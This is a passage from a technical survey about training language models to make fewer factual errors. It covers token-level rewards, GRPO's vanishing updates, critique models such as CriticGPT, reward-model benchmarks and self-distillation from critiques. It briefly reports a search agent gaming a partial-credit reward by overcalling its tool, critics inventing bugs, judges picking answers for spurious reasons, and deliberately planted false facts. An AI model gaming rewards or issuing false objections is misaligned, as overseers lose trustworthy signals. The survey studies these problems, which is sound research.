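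More independent measures also support BALTO. On ConFiQA, where a program matches answers to a reference, BALTO scored 80.2% with the 8B model, compared with 74.4% for the claim-share reward and 70.6% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared BALTO's answers with those of the other reinforcement learning methods on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, and BALTO won 11 of the 12 match-ups. It lost to the claim-share reward on FinLLM-Eval with the 4B model, where the claim-share reward won 57.7% of the time. The results with Llama-3.1-8B were similar, but on FinLLM-Eval BALTO's combined score was only 1.1 points above those of FSPO and the claim-share reward.

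### Spans that are too wide and labels that are wrong

The developers varied BALTO's weights and labels on FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Error-free answers | Informativeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| No weight on supported tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| Every supported token gets +1 | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4 |
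| Supported weights halved | 87.5% | 43.4% | 38.0 |
| Supported weights doubled | 90.2% | 54.1% | 48.8 |
| 20% of wrong tokens escape the penalty | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens count as wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Penalising whole claims lowered the combined score to 38.6, below the 46.9 that GRPO reached with a simple claim-share reward. Token-level training can do worse than a single score for the whole answer if the penalised spans are too wide. The right figure was in the documents, so the policy usually needed to change only a number or a name. Penalising the rest of the claim made the policy less likely to write a sentence that needed only one small correction.

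The weights on supported text matter as well. Without them, answers became less informative and less accurate. With a fixed reward of +1, the policy instead wrote many more claims, but half its answers contained an error.

False alarms do more harm than missed errors in the last two rows, but they also affect far more tokens. In the example with 2 wrong and 40 supported tokens, missing 20% of the wrong ones affects 0.4 tokens per answer on average, while mislabelling 20% of the supported ones affects 8. The false alarms would outnumber the real errors four to one. At that ratio, each missed error does more harm than each false alarm.

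Real detectors make a different mix of mistakes from the one in the experiment. The best span detector that Su and colleagues trained had 61% precision and 56% recall, measured on characters. If those figures also held for tokens, it would miss about 0.9 of the 2 wrong tokens (a 44% miss rate) and wrongly mark about 0.7 of the 40 supported ones (a false-alarm rate below 2%). The experiment therefore had too few missed errors and too many false alarms.

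The artificial mistakes were also random, so they could average out over many answers. A real verifier may wrongly flag every rounded figure or paraphrase, and the policy would then learn to avoid rounding and paraphrasing.

### When every sampled answer fails

GRPO's update is zero when every answer in a group gets the same binary reward, whether all fail or all pass. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual training charts of loss and accuracy can look stable even when the updates have stopped working.

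If each answer passes with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which exceeds one half when p is below 8.3%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups produced no gradient at the worst point in training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two GRPO runs and found that those with more all-failing problems performed worse (correlation −0.86). Weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much the missing gradients matter.

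*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples again to replace groups with identical rewards. GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. Both can leave out the prompts on which the model most consistently makes factual errors. RL-ZVP builds advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. This restores a gradient, but uncertainty alone can't identify a wrong year that the model states confidently.

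A claim share usually avoids the problem, and BALTO always does because it never compares answers. If all eight biographies give the wrong year, BALTO penalises the year in all eight.

*BALTO* also considers the opposite extreme, in which failures are rare. It finds that GRPO's penalty on a failing answer grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 100%. That holds for an infinitely large group, but in a group of eight answers, the penalty on a single failure can't exceed √7, or about 2.65.

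### Why two studies disagree about binary rewards

In *BALTO*'s experiments, the claim-share reward had a better combined score than the binary reward on all three tests with Qwen3-8B and on two of three with Qwen3-4B. But Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the same two models and found the binary reward better.

Missing gradients are unlikely to be the main reason. On FinLLM-Eval, binary training raised the 8B model's rate of error-free answers from 34.6% to 90.2%, close to the 91.7% reached with the claim share. It scored lower on informativeness, at 39.1% compared with 51.1%.

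Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from how they measured useful content. In the study by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the binary reward more than halved the number of claims in biographies but removed hardly any correct ones. Most of those biographies would count as uninformative under *BALTO*'s rule. The studies mostly agree when DeepSeek-V3.2 judges the answers instead. In three of four cases, the binary-trained models then did better against BALTO than the claim-share models did. On RAGTruth, for example, the binary-trained 8B model won 45.1% of its comparisons with BALTO, while the claim-share model won 37.2%.

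The tasks differ too. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave the documents only to the verifier, so the models had to answer from memory. If a model can't produce the right date, it can do little better than leave it out, which a binary reward encourages. In *BALTO*'s tests, the prompt contains the date, so leaving it out loses information unnecessarily.

The two binary rewards also followed different rules. Chen, Asai and colleagues failed an answer only if retrieved web passages contradicted it, whereas *BALTO* failed an answer if the supplied documents didn't support every claim in it. *BALTO*'s stricter rule makes sense when those documents define what counts as an error. With web evidence, it would penalise true claims when the search missed the passages that support them.

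When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia page instead of web results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. They also had two people audit VeriScore's automatic verdicts. Where both people agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were supported, but only 65% of those it rejected were unsupported. A claim-share reward based on such verdicts would penalise many true claims. The contradiction rule avoids some of these false alarms, but it also leaves unsupported inventions unpenalised.

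The verifier models also differed. Chen, Asai and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which checked the whole answer at once for the binary reward. *BALTO* used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which checked claims one by one for both rewards.

Finally, Chen, Asai and colleagues used a KL penalty and found that answers became too short when the penalty was weak. The GRPO objective in *BALTO* doesn't include one. This may explain why the 4B model's informativeness was only 21% on RAGTruth and 23% on FinLLM-Eval after binary training. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

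*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends a binary reward when the task is truly pass-or-fail and the model already passes sometimes. A graded reward helps when most attempts fail, but a model can raise it without improving at the task. In one example, a search agent earned partial credit for words that overlapped with the right answer. Its rewards varied enough for GRPO to learn from, but the agent began calling its search tool excessively, and training collapsed.

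## Critiques as help for raters and reward models

A span label can mark "2023" in Teixeira's biography as wrong. A critique can also give the reason (he became a citizen, but not that year), the evidence (the Wikipedia sentence that dates it to November 2020) and the correction. The evidence is especially useful to the next reader, who can check a quoted sentence in seconds but might need minutes to find it.

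Nothing in the format guarantees any of this. A critic could also write one of these about the biography:

| Critique | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Some of the dates look unreliable" | Too vague to locate the error |
| "The account of his fights is dull" | Misses the error |
| "The birthplace is wrong" | Alleges an error where the biography is right |
| "The citizenship date should be 2021" | Finds the error but gives a wrong correction |

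Both people and reward models can use critiques when they judge an answer. A critique that wrongly calls a true statement false can lead to a penalty on that statement, just as a wrong sentence label can. The next section covers training the policy itself on critiques.

### Helping people find flaws in summaries

Unaided raters miss many errors, so researchers at OpenAI tried showing them a model's critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on human-written critiques of short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. People then listed all the flaws they could find in new summaries. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

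Raters who were given critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. For model-written summaries, they found a flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The number of omissions they listed rose most, while the number of inaccuracies rose modestly.

Readers could have listed more criticisms with help only because they accepted false ones. To test this, the researchers had some summary writers plant a subtle flaw and describe it separately. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers also judged the readers' criticisms, and accepted as valid 73% of those made without help and 71% of those made with it. Because readers made more criticisms with help, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23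 to 0.39.

The same model could also answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared these answers with the model's critiques by using each to choose the better of two summaries. They scored the answers by the probability the model gave to "yes", and the critiques by how serious people judged the flaw they described to be. The yes-or-no answers led to better choices, so the model apparently had information about flaws that it left out of its critiques. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

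The researchers raise another possible explanation, that the model recognised the style of people who tended to write worse summaries without detecting any particular flaw. The gap also depended on the task, since the critiques did better than the yes-or-no answers on addition and reading comprehension.

### CriticGPT and invented errors

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. Their model, CriticGPT, quotes parts of a program and comments on each one. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described them, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train the critic to score well on it. Knowing the bug helped contractors judge the critiques. When the researchers left out the inserted bugs, contractors agreed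 less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics did much worse.

On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time. The model also caught substantially more of the bugs, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, raters preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time. Human raters had already caught all of these bugs, so the set probably left out the hardest ones. The inserted bugs were harder to find, but they differed from ChatGPT's usual mistakes.

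These results bear only indirectly on factual claims. The contractors could run the code, and a careful reader can often find a bug in the program itself, but a reader can't tell from a biography alone that 2023 is the wrong year. One test did use mostly answers that weren't about code. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers that harshly only 6% of the time.

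The difference between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and those reviewers had just read an argument against the answer. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the reviewers didn't report a problem that serious.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but invented more as well, and the models that invented the most also tended to catch the most. McAleese and colleagues therefore built a search that generates 28 critiques of each program and picks the one with the highest value of

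reward model's score + w × number of passages quoted

A larger w favours longer critiques, which find more bugs but also invent more. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs and quibbles than the model alone.

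Invented errors are a greater problem when real ones are rare. Of the roughly 44 claims in Teixeira's biography, one is false. A critic that always catches it but also objects to 5% of true claims would make about two false objections along with the correct one. More recent models still make false objections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers? (2026)* found that models often reject correct code, confidently citing requirements that nobody stated or speculating about failures.

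A rater may also accept a false criticism because it sounds convincing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a person check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways to help people check facts in AI answers. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, verdict and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For someone checking Teixeira's citizenship, the sentence from Wikipedia may therefore be safer than a confident statement that the year is wrong.

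### Adding critiques to a reward model's input

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) gave critiques to a reward model instead of a person. A language model writes a short critique of each answer, and the reward model takes the prompt, answer and critique as input and outputs a score. They trained the reward model with the usual loss for comparisons, adjusted to favor a larger gap between the two scores when the rater had a stronger preference.

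The researchers trained reward models on 5,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised average accuracy by 16 percentage points for a reward model built on Llama-2 7B and by 14 points for one built on a 35-billion-parameter base model. Critiques by a small chat model, Llama-2 7B, made the smaller reward model less accurate. A reward model built on Command R, which had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, was most accurate without critiques.

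Ye and colleagues' best-known estimate is that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. This matches their finding that a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did better than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Each of the 5,000 pairs had two critiques, so the ratio of 40 is per pair with critiques, not per critique. Weaker critics gave lower ratios. With critiques by Command R+, 5,000 pairs were worth about 90,000 ordinary ones, a ratio of 18, and for two other critics the ratio was about 12. Ye and colleagues limit the figure of 40 to cases with little training data, strong critiques, a weak starting model and tasks that require reasoning.

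The estimate measures how accurately a reward model predicts preferences, not how well it detects factual errors. RewardBench covers chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning, but has no separate category for factual accuracy. A critique can correct a ranking by pointing out that an answer refused a harmless request, without giving any information about false statements. The critics' only input was also the prompt and the answer, so a critique could help the reward model catch a wrong year only if the critic had learned the right one and the reward model hadn't.

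Some of the improvement may come from the critic's own judgement, since it also writes critiques of the test answers. The researchers checked this by having Command R+ score each answer directly from 0 to 10. It ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, far fewer than the reward models that used its critiques. But guessing would get 50% right, so the low figure probably reflects ties, which counted as failures. The comparison doesn't rule out that the critic's judgement explains some of the improvement. The study didn't train a policy with any of these reward models.

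### Reward models on factual questions

RewardBench's successor tests factual accuracy separately. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 475 prompts from real users and paired each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some answers came from models responding normally, and others from models with instructions to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged each answer independently, and the researchers used only the labels on which both agreed. A reward model passes if it ranks the accurate answer first, so guessing scores 25%. These are some of the results:

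| Model | Output | Accurate answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | Language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Score only | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model as judge | 67.4% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current judges are probably better. Still, a small reward model that outputs only a number beat several much larger models used as judges, so a reward model doesn't need to write a critique to do well on this test.

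If Skywork's mistakes are spread evenly over the three inaccurate answers, its choice provides about 1.1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the accurate one. The test provides little information about false statements that most language models miss, because an answer with a wrong date, for example, can enter the benchmark as accurate if both judging models miss the error.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

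Many newer reward models, called generative reward models, write an explanation before they choose between two answers. Developers usually train them by rewarding only the choice, so a model that chooses a biography for its bullet points gets the same reward as one that chooses it because it found a wrong year in the other.

To study these explanations, researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3* (2025) provides written feedback from more than 7,000 people in over 80 regions. A separate group used the feedback to edit the answers. The feedback concerns helpfulness in general, so much of it isn't about facts. For example, the instructions encouraged people reviewing code to say whether it had enough comments.

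Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split explanations from this dataset into separate reasons, three to seven per comparison. They had 19 language models judge the same answers and list five reasons each, and measured what share of the human reasons each model found. Even the best models found only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini made the right choice about equally often, but o3-mini's share was almost 50% lower.

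In one example, the user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that people preferred. o3 detected that the other answer broke the length limit and omitted the product's name. o3-mini relied on the preferred answer's emoji and its heading, which labeled the advertisements as under 100 characters.

Rewarding a judge only for its choice between two answers made its explanations worse. The share of human reasons that it found fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Vague statements, such as "the code has a logical error", replaced specific ones. When the researchers multiplied the reward for the choice by a score for matching the human reasons, the share of human reasons found rose to 37%. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench,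 a difficult test for judges, a model trained this way scored 73.4%, compared with 65.6% for one rewarded only for its choices.

Scoring a judge by how well its reasons match people's reasons works less well for errors that people overlook. The score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come first. Suppose raters gave two valid reasons for preferring one biography but missed a wrong year in the other. A judge that lists only those two reasons scores 1. A judge that lists the wrong year first and then the same two reasons scores (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58, because the wrong year matches none of the raters' reasons.

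*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge makes the right choice for a reason that doesn't match a reference explanation. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices had mismatched reasons, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. The researchers then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B became much worse at general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the other continued to improve. The judges may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the mismatched reasons caused the decline.

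The reference explanations also have weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them and also judged whether other explanations matched them. It had the lowest mismatch rate of any judge, at most 5.6%, which is unsurprising since it was being compared with its own work. On two of the three benchmarks, it wrote the explanation after seeing which answer was preferred. If people had preferred a biography for its lively style despite a wrong year, Gemini would have had to justify that choice.

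### Checking an explanation without a reference

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCert, a method that gives each explanation three scores without using reference explanations. Soundness measures whether the explanation's statements follow from the evidence it cites. Coverage measures whether it addresses the important differences between the answers, which another model lists without seeing the explanation. Decision support measures whether the verified statements are enough to justify the choice. The quality score Q is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another.

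DeCert also learns from pairs of judgements that make the same correct choice but differ in how well they explain it. Training reduced reasons that didn't support their conclusion from 21.5% to 3.3%. Claims that one answer was more correct, without specific evidence, fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%. In another test, the researchers edited an answer to change an important fact about the comparison. After training, the Llama-3.1-8B judge's explanations reflected the change 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%.

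The evidence in these checks comes from the prompt and the two answers. DeCert can therefore detect that a judge has misquoted the biography, but it can't establish when Teixeira became a citizen unless one of those texts settles the question. It also puts agreement with the preference label ahead of the quality of the explanation. Each judgement's total score is

(O + λQ) / (1 + λ)

where O is 1 if the choice matches the label and 0 otherwise, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the label favours the lively biography with the wrong year. A judge that finds the error and chooses the other biography scores less than one half, however good its evidence. A judge that chooses the lively biography for its style scores more than one half, even with a poor explanation.

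The same difficulty arises when a judge works from a rubric, here a list of yes-or-no questions about the answers. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested rubrics that models wrote for themselves on 300 comparisons in which the worse answer had the more attractive style:

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random choice | 48.3% | 62.4% |
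| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the difference between good and poor rubrics follows from how they were rated. Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a judge to ignore misleading rubrics, which raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%. In their training data, a rubric is helpful if it moves the judge towards the preference label and misleading if it moves the judge away. The question "Does the biography give the right year of citizenship?" could therefore count as misleading when the rater preferred a biography with the wrong year.

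*RightDiff* (2026), a still newer method, has the judge identify the differences between two answers before it derives criteria and applies them. The judge's reward also depends on whether it found the right differences, which makes it harder to earn full reward by choosing correctly and inventing a reason afterwards.

A judge also needs a way to check which of two differing dates is right. *OpenReward* (2025) argues that reward models can't reliably verify such claims from memory, and gives them search tools to retrieve evidence while they judge. With search, a judge could find Teixeira's citizenship date and quote the source in its critique. But if training rewards only the final choice, a judge that finds the date gets no more reward than one that reaches the same choice by comparing length or style.

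## Training the model on critiques and corrections

A judge who reads the critique "He became a citizen in November 2020, not 2023" may score Teixeira's biography more accurately, but a policy trained on that score never receives the right year. The policy can learn the year only if the text of the critique affects which tokens training makes more likely. Researchers have tried this in three ways. The policy can revise its answer using the critique and then train on the revision. It can learn to give the same answer without the critique that it gives with the critique. Or it can learn to predict the critique.

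### Training on revisions

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried the first approach on summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote feedback on 100 summaries by InstructGPT, had the same model write 20 revisions of each, and kept the revision most similar to the feedback. They then trained GPT-3 to write that revision from the post alone, so the finished model needs no feedback. People preferred its summaries to ones written by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, the difference could be due to chance.

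Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) later ran a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, using crowdworkers' feedback on 5,000 summaries. They compared the trained models with better human-written summaries. The model trained on revisions won 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the model trained on unrevised summaries. When the researchers also used a reward model trained on comparisons to choose the best of 64 summaries, the win rate rose to 50.8%. The comparisons therefore added something that the model had not learned from the revisions.

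Only 57.4% of the chosen revisions fixed the main problem described in the feedback, compared with 30.8% of revisions written without the feedback. Training on a revision reinforces any error left in it. Neither study measured factual accuracy separately, and both used models that are now very old.

*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) used critiques to correct factual errors. For its dataset, DeFacto, annotators checked 2,561 machine-written news summaries and found that 71% contained something the article did not support. They explained each error, wrote an instruction for fixing it, and corrected the summary, though later researchers found the explanations incomplete. Liu, Deb and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter model to make the corrections. On an automatic measure of consistency with the article,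 the original summaries scored 0.704, the model's edits scored 0.835 without an instruction and 0.904 with one, and the annotators' own corrections scored 0.905.

With a precise instruction, the model therefore edited almost as well as humans. But it always had a summary to edit and the article to check it against, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would make fewer errors in a first draft. Revisions can also supply preference pairs, as in the experiments on edited spans, but here the model just imitates them.

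### Giving the corrected answer on the first attempt

Song and colleagues start from a conversation with two attempts. The policy π receives a prompt x₀ and writes an answer y₀. A critic writes a critique c₀, and the prompt, answer and critique together form a new prompt, x₁. The policy then writes a second answer, y₁. Ordinary multi-turn training maximises the total reward for both answers:

J_multi = E[ R(x₀, y₀) + R(x₀, y₁) ]

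Users usually see only the first answer, so the researchers want to maximise

J_single = E[ R(x₀, y) ], with y drawn from π(·|x₀)

Multi-turn training can make a model better at following corrections without improving its first answer. When the model is rewarded for writing "2020" in a revised biography, the update makes "2020" more likely after a prompt that already contains the critique. It doesn't directly make "2020" more likely when the model sees only the original question.

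Their first method, self-distillation, takes the second answer and trains the policy to write it in response to the original prompt. The gradient is

E[ A · ∇ log π(y₁|x₀) ], with y₁ drawn from π(·|x₁)

The answer comes from x₁, but the probability that training changes is the one given x₀. The advantage A is the second answer's reward minus a baseline:

A = R(x₀, y₁) − average reward of the first answers

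GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the second answers from each one's reward. That fails when critiques work well, because if every second answer is right, every advantage is zero. With eight answers and a 99% success rate after the critique, only about 8% of groups would produce any update. Using the average reward of the first answers as the baseline avoids this. If a quarter of the first answers are right, a correct second answer has an advantage of 0.75. The update disappears only once the first answers are all right too.

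The method also leaves out a standard statistical correction. Because the model generates y₁ from a prompt that includes the critique, an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J_single would multiply each update by π(y₁|x₀)/π(y₁|x₁). This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so it varies enormously. If each token in a 200-token answer is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and more successful without this correction, even compared with versions that limited the ratio's size.

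Leaving out the ratio matters especially for facts the model rarely states. Suppose the policy gives the right year a probability of 1% from the original prompt and 95% after the critique, and the reward is 1 only for the right year. With the full ratio, the average weight on the right year is about 0.01, the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the ratio, it is about 0.94, so the update can teach the policy an answer it would hardly ever have found without the critique.

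Every token in the second answer still gets the same advantage, so this method can also reinforce errors that the critic missed.

### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' second method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critic's feedback on a given answer. The loss is −log π(c₀|x₀, y₀), using a prompt that asks for a critique. Training maximises J_multi minus λ times this loss. The answer is fixed input, so this term doesn't directly reward or penalise what it says.

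The researchers think training on critiques should improve first answers because critiques provide information even when every attempt fails. If only a fraction ε of answers succeed, estimating the direction of an ordinary reward update takes on the order of 1/ε answers. A critique of a failed answer still supplies a target for every token in the critique, and learning to predict those tokens changes internal representations that the policy also uses to write answers. Their proof assumes a simplified model and a fixed set of answers.

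They tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the critic. The table shows results for the model's first answers, given without a critique. Puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages, and writing scores run from 1 to 10.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
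| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On most tests, ordinary training with two attempts improved the first answer about as much as training with one. On Binary Matrix it improved the first answer much more, so critiques in the conversation can sometimes improve first answers without a special objective. Both new methods did better on every test shown, but by much less in mathematics than on the puzzles.

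Self-distillation did worse on both tasks the researchers tried when they replaced each critique with a sentence that only marked the answer as correct or incorrect. Imitating only the correct second answers, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' approach, also did worse than self-distillation.

None of these tests measures factual accuracy. A critique of a logic puzzle can teach the model a method that works on other puzzles, but learning when Teixeira became a citizen doesn't tell it when another fighter did.

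DeFacto provides some evidence about predicting critiques of factual errors. Liu and colleagues trained their largest model to explain the error before editing a summary, and its consistency score rose from 0.835 to 0.867. Training it to write an editing instruction first lowered the score to 0.804. With a smaller model, T5-3B, both versions helped slightly. As before, the models were given the article and edited existing text.

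### Changing the prediction at the wrong word

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces SDPO, a training method that doesn't need a second answer. As described in *MulFeRL* (2026), which uses SDPO as a baseline, the policy writes an answer and GPT-4o critiques it. A slowly updated copy of the policy, called the teacher, is given the critique and recalculates the probabilities for each token of the original answer. Training then moves the policy's probabilities when it isn't given the critique towards the teacher's.

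Suppose the policy gives "2023" a probability of 60% and "2020" a probability of 10%. After reading the critique, the teacher might give "2020" a probability of 95%. Training would then lower the policy's probability for the wrong year and raise it for the right one at the same position. If the critique doesn't affect the teacher's predictions elsewhere, the true sentences stay as they are. In principle, this combines the precise location of a span label with the replacement text of a correction.

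The teacher's predictions may also change for other reasons. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) studied a related method that gives the teacher a worked solution to a mathematics problem. Much of the training signal came from the wording of the teacher's prompt rather than the solution. With critiques, a similar effect could change the wording of sentences that nobody criticised.

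The teacher also has information that the policy won't have later. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student trained to match such a teacher generally learns an average over everything the teacher might have been told, which can make the student less certain. This is less of a problem for a citizenship date, because every accurate critique gives the same year. But the student can't work out the year from the question, so it has to memorise the answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, considers extra information safe when the student can reconstruct it from what it will see later, and harmful when the student must memorise it.

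The student may also copy the teacher's confidence without learning what the teacher knows. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that training on a better-informed teacher can suppress expressions of uncertainty and weaken reasoning on unfamiliar problems. For example, a teacher that has just read the right date has no reason to hedge, so the student may learn to give a date without hedging even when it doesn't know the date.

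Other researchers have modified the teacher or the critic. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) finds only modest gains from this kind of self-distillation alone, and adds a loss for predicting the feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the teacher to make better use of critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critic when its critiques lead to better revisions.

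### Do later answers contain fewer false statements?

Few experiments directly test whether critiques reduce factual errors in later answers that the model writes without help. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a suitable test, Trivia Fantasy. It uses 20 fictional facts that neither the student nor the teacher knows, so all the new information has to come from a judge's feedback. The student then answers the training questions again without feedback. This can show whether a fact is stored in the student's weights, but not whether the student uses it in a biography or becomes more careful about other facts.

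The closest evidence from long answers comes from Prasad and colleagues, who trained a model to correct or retract flagged false claims. Each claim was handled in a separate conversation, but the model also made 10% fewer false claims in its ordinary answers, which the reward had never scored. The trained model's token probabilities differed from the original model's by 10–20% more on unsupported claims than on supported ones, though this varied considerably between runs. The rewards came from internal probes, so the model wasn't learning from written critiques.

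In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained models on false statements about capital cities. They then continued training a Qwen model on data that left out the affected countries, and the number of prompts that produced the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Leaving a falsehood out of later training is therefore not enough to remove it. A correction can work, since training on matching true statements suppressed the false answers. But these errors had been planted deliberately and recently, and the model trained on true statements, not on critiques of its own answers. The researchers also found that a model could state a fact correctly and still make a decision that didn't reflect it.

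Training on corrections can make a model reject true claims as well as false ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the training data for the Tülu 3 model, which included about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that correctly rejected the premise. The resulting model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the examples or adding similar questions with true premises reduced the problem. Critiques that mention dates only to correct them could likewise make a model reject correct dates.

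Better revisions don't guarantee better first answers either. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) trained a model to revise its answers about images using reports from an error detector. The revised answers became more accurate during training, but the first answers still contained many errors. The developers attribute this to their choice of difficult training examples, so the result doesn't settle whether the first answers had improved.

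### What replaces a false statement

If training makes the wrong year less likely, the model has to write something else:

| Outcome | What the biography might say |
|---|---|
| Correction | "He became an American citizen in November 2020" |
| Vaguer claim | "He later became an American citizen" |
| Omission | Nothing about citizenship |
| Admission | "I don't know when he became a citizen" |
| New error | "He became an American citizen in 2018" |

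A penalty on "2023" doesn't specify what should replace it. The outcome depends on how likely the model already was to produce each alternative and on what else the reward favours. Some models trained with binary rewards, for instance, learned to leave claims out or say they didn't know.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which trains models to describe a network's internal activity in words, gives an example of the second outcome. Penalising false claims throughout training reduced their number, but apparently by making the descriptions vaguer and more hedged rather than more informative. Counting only false claims would make this look like an improvement.

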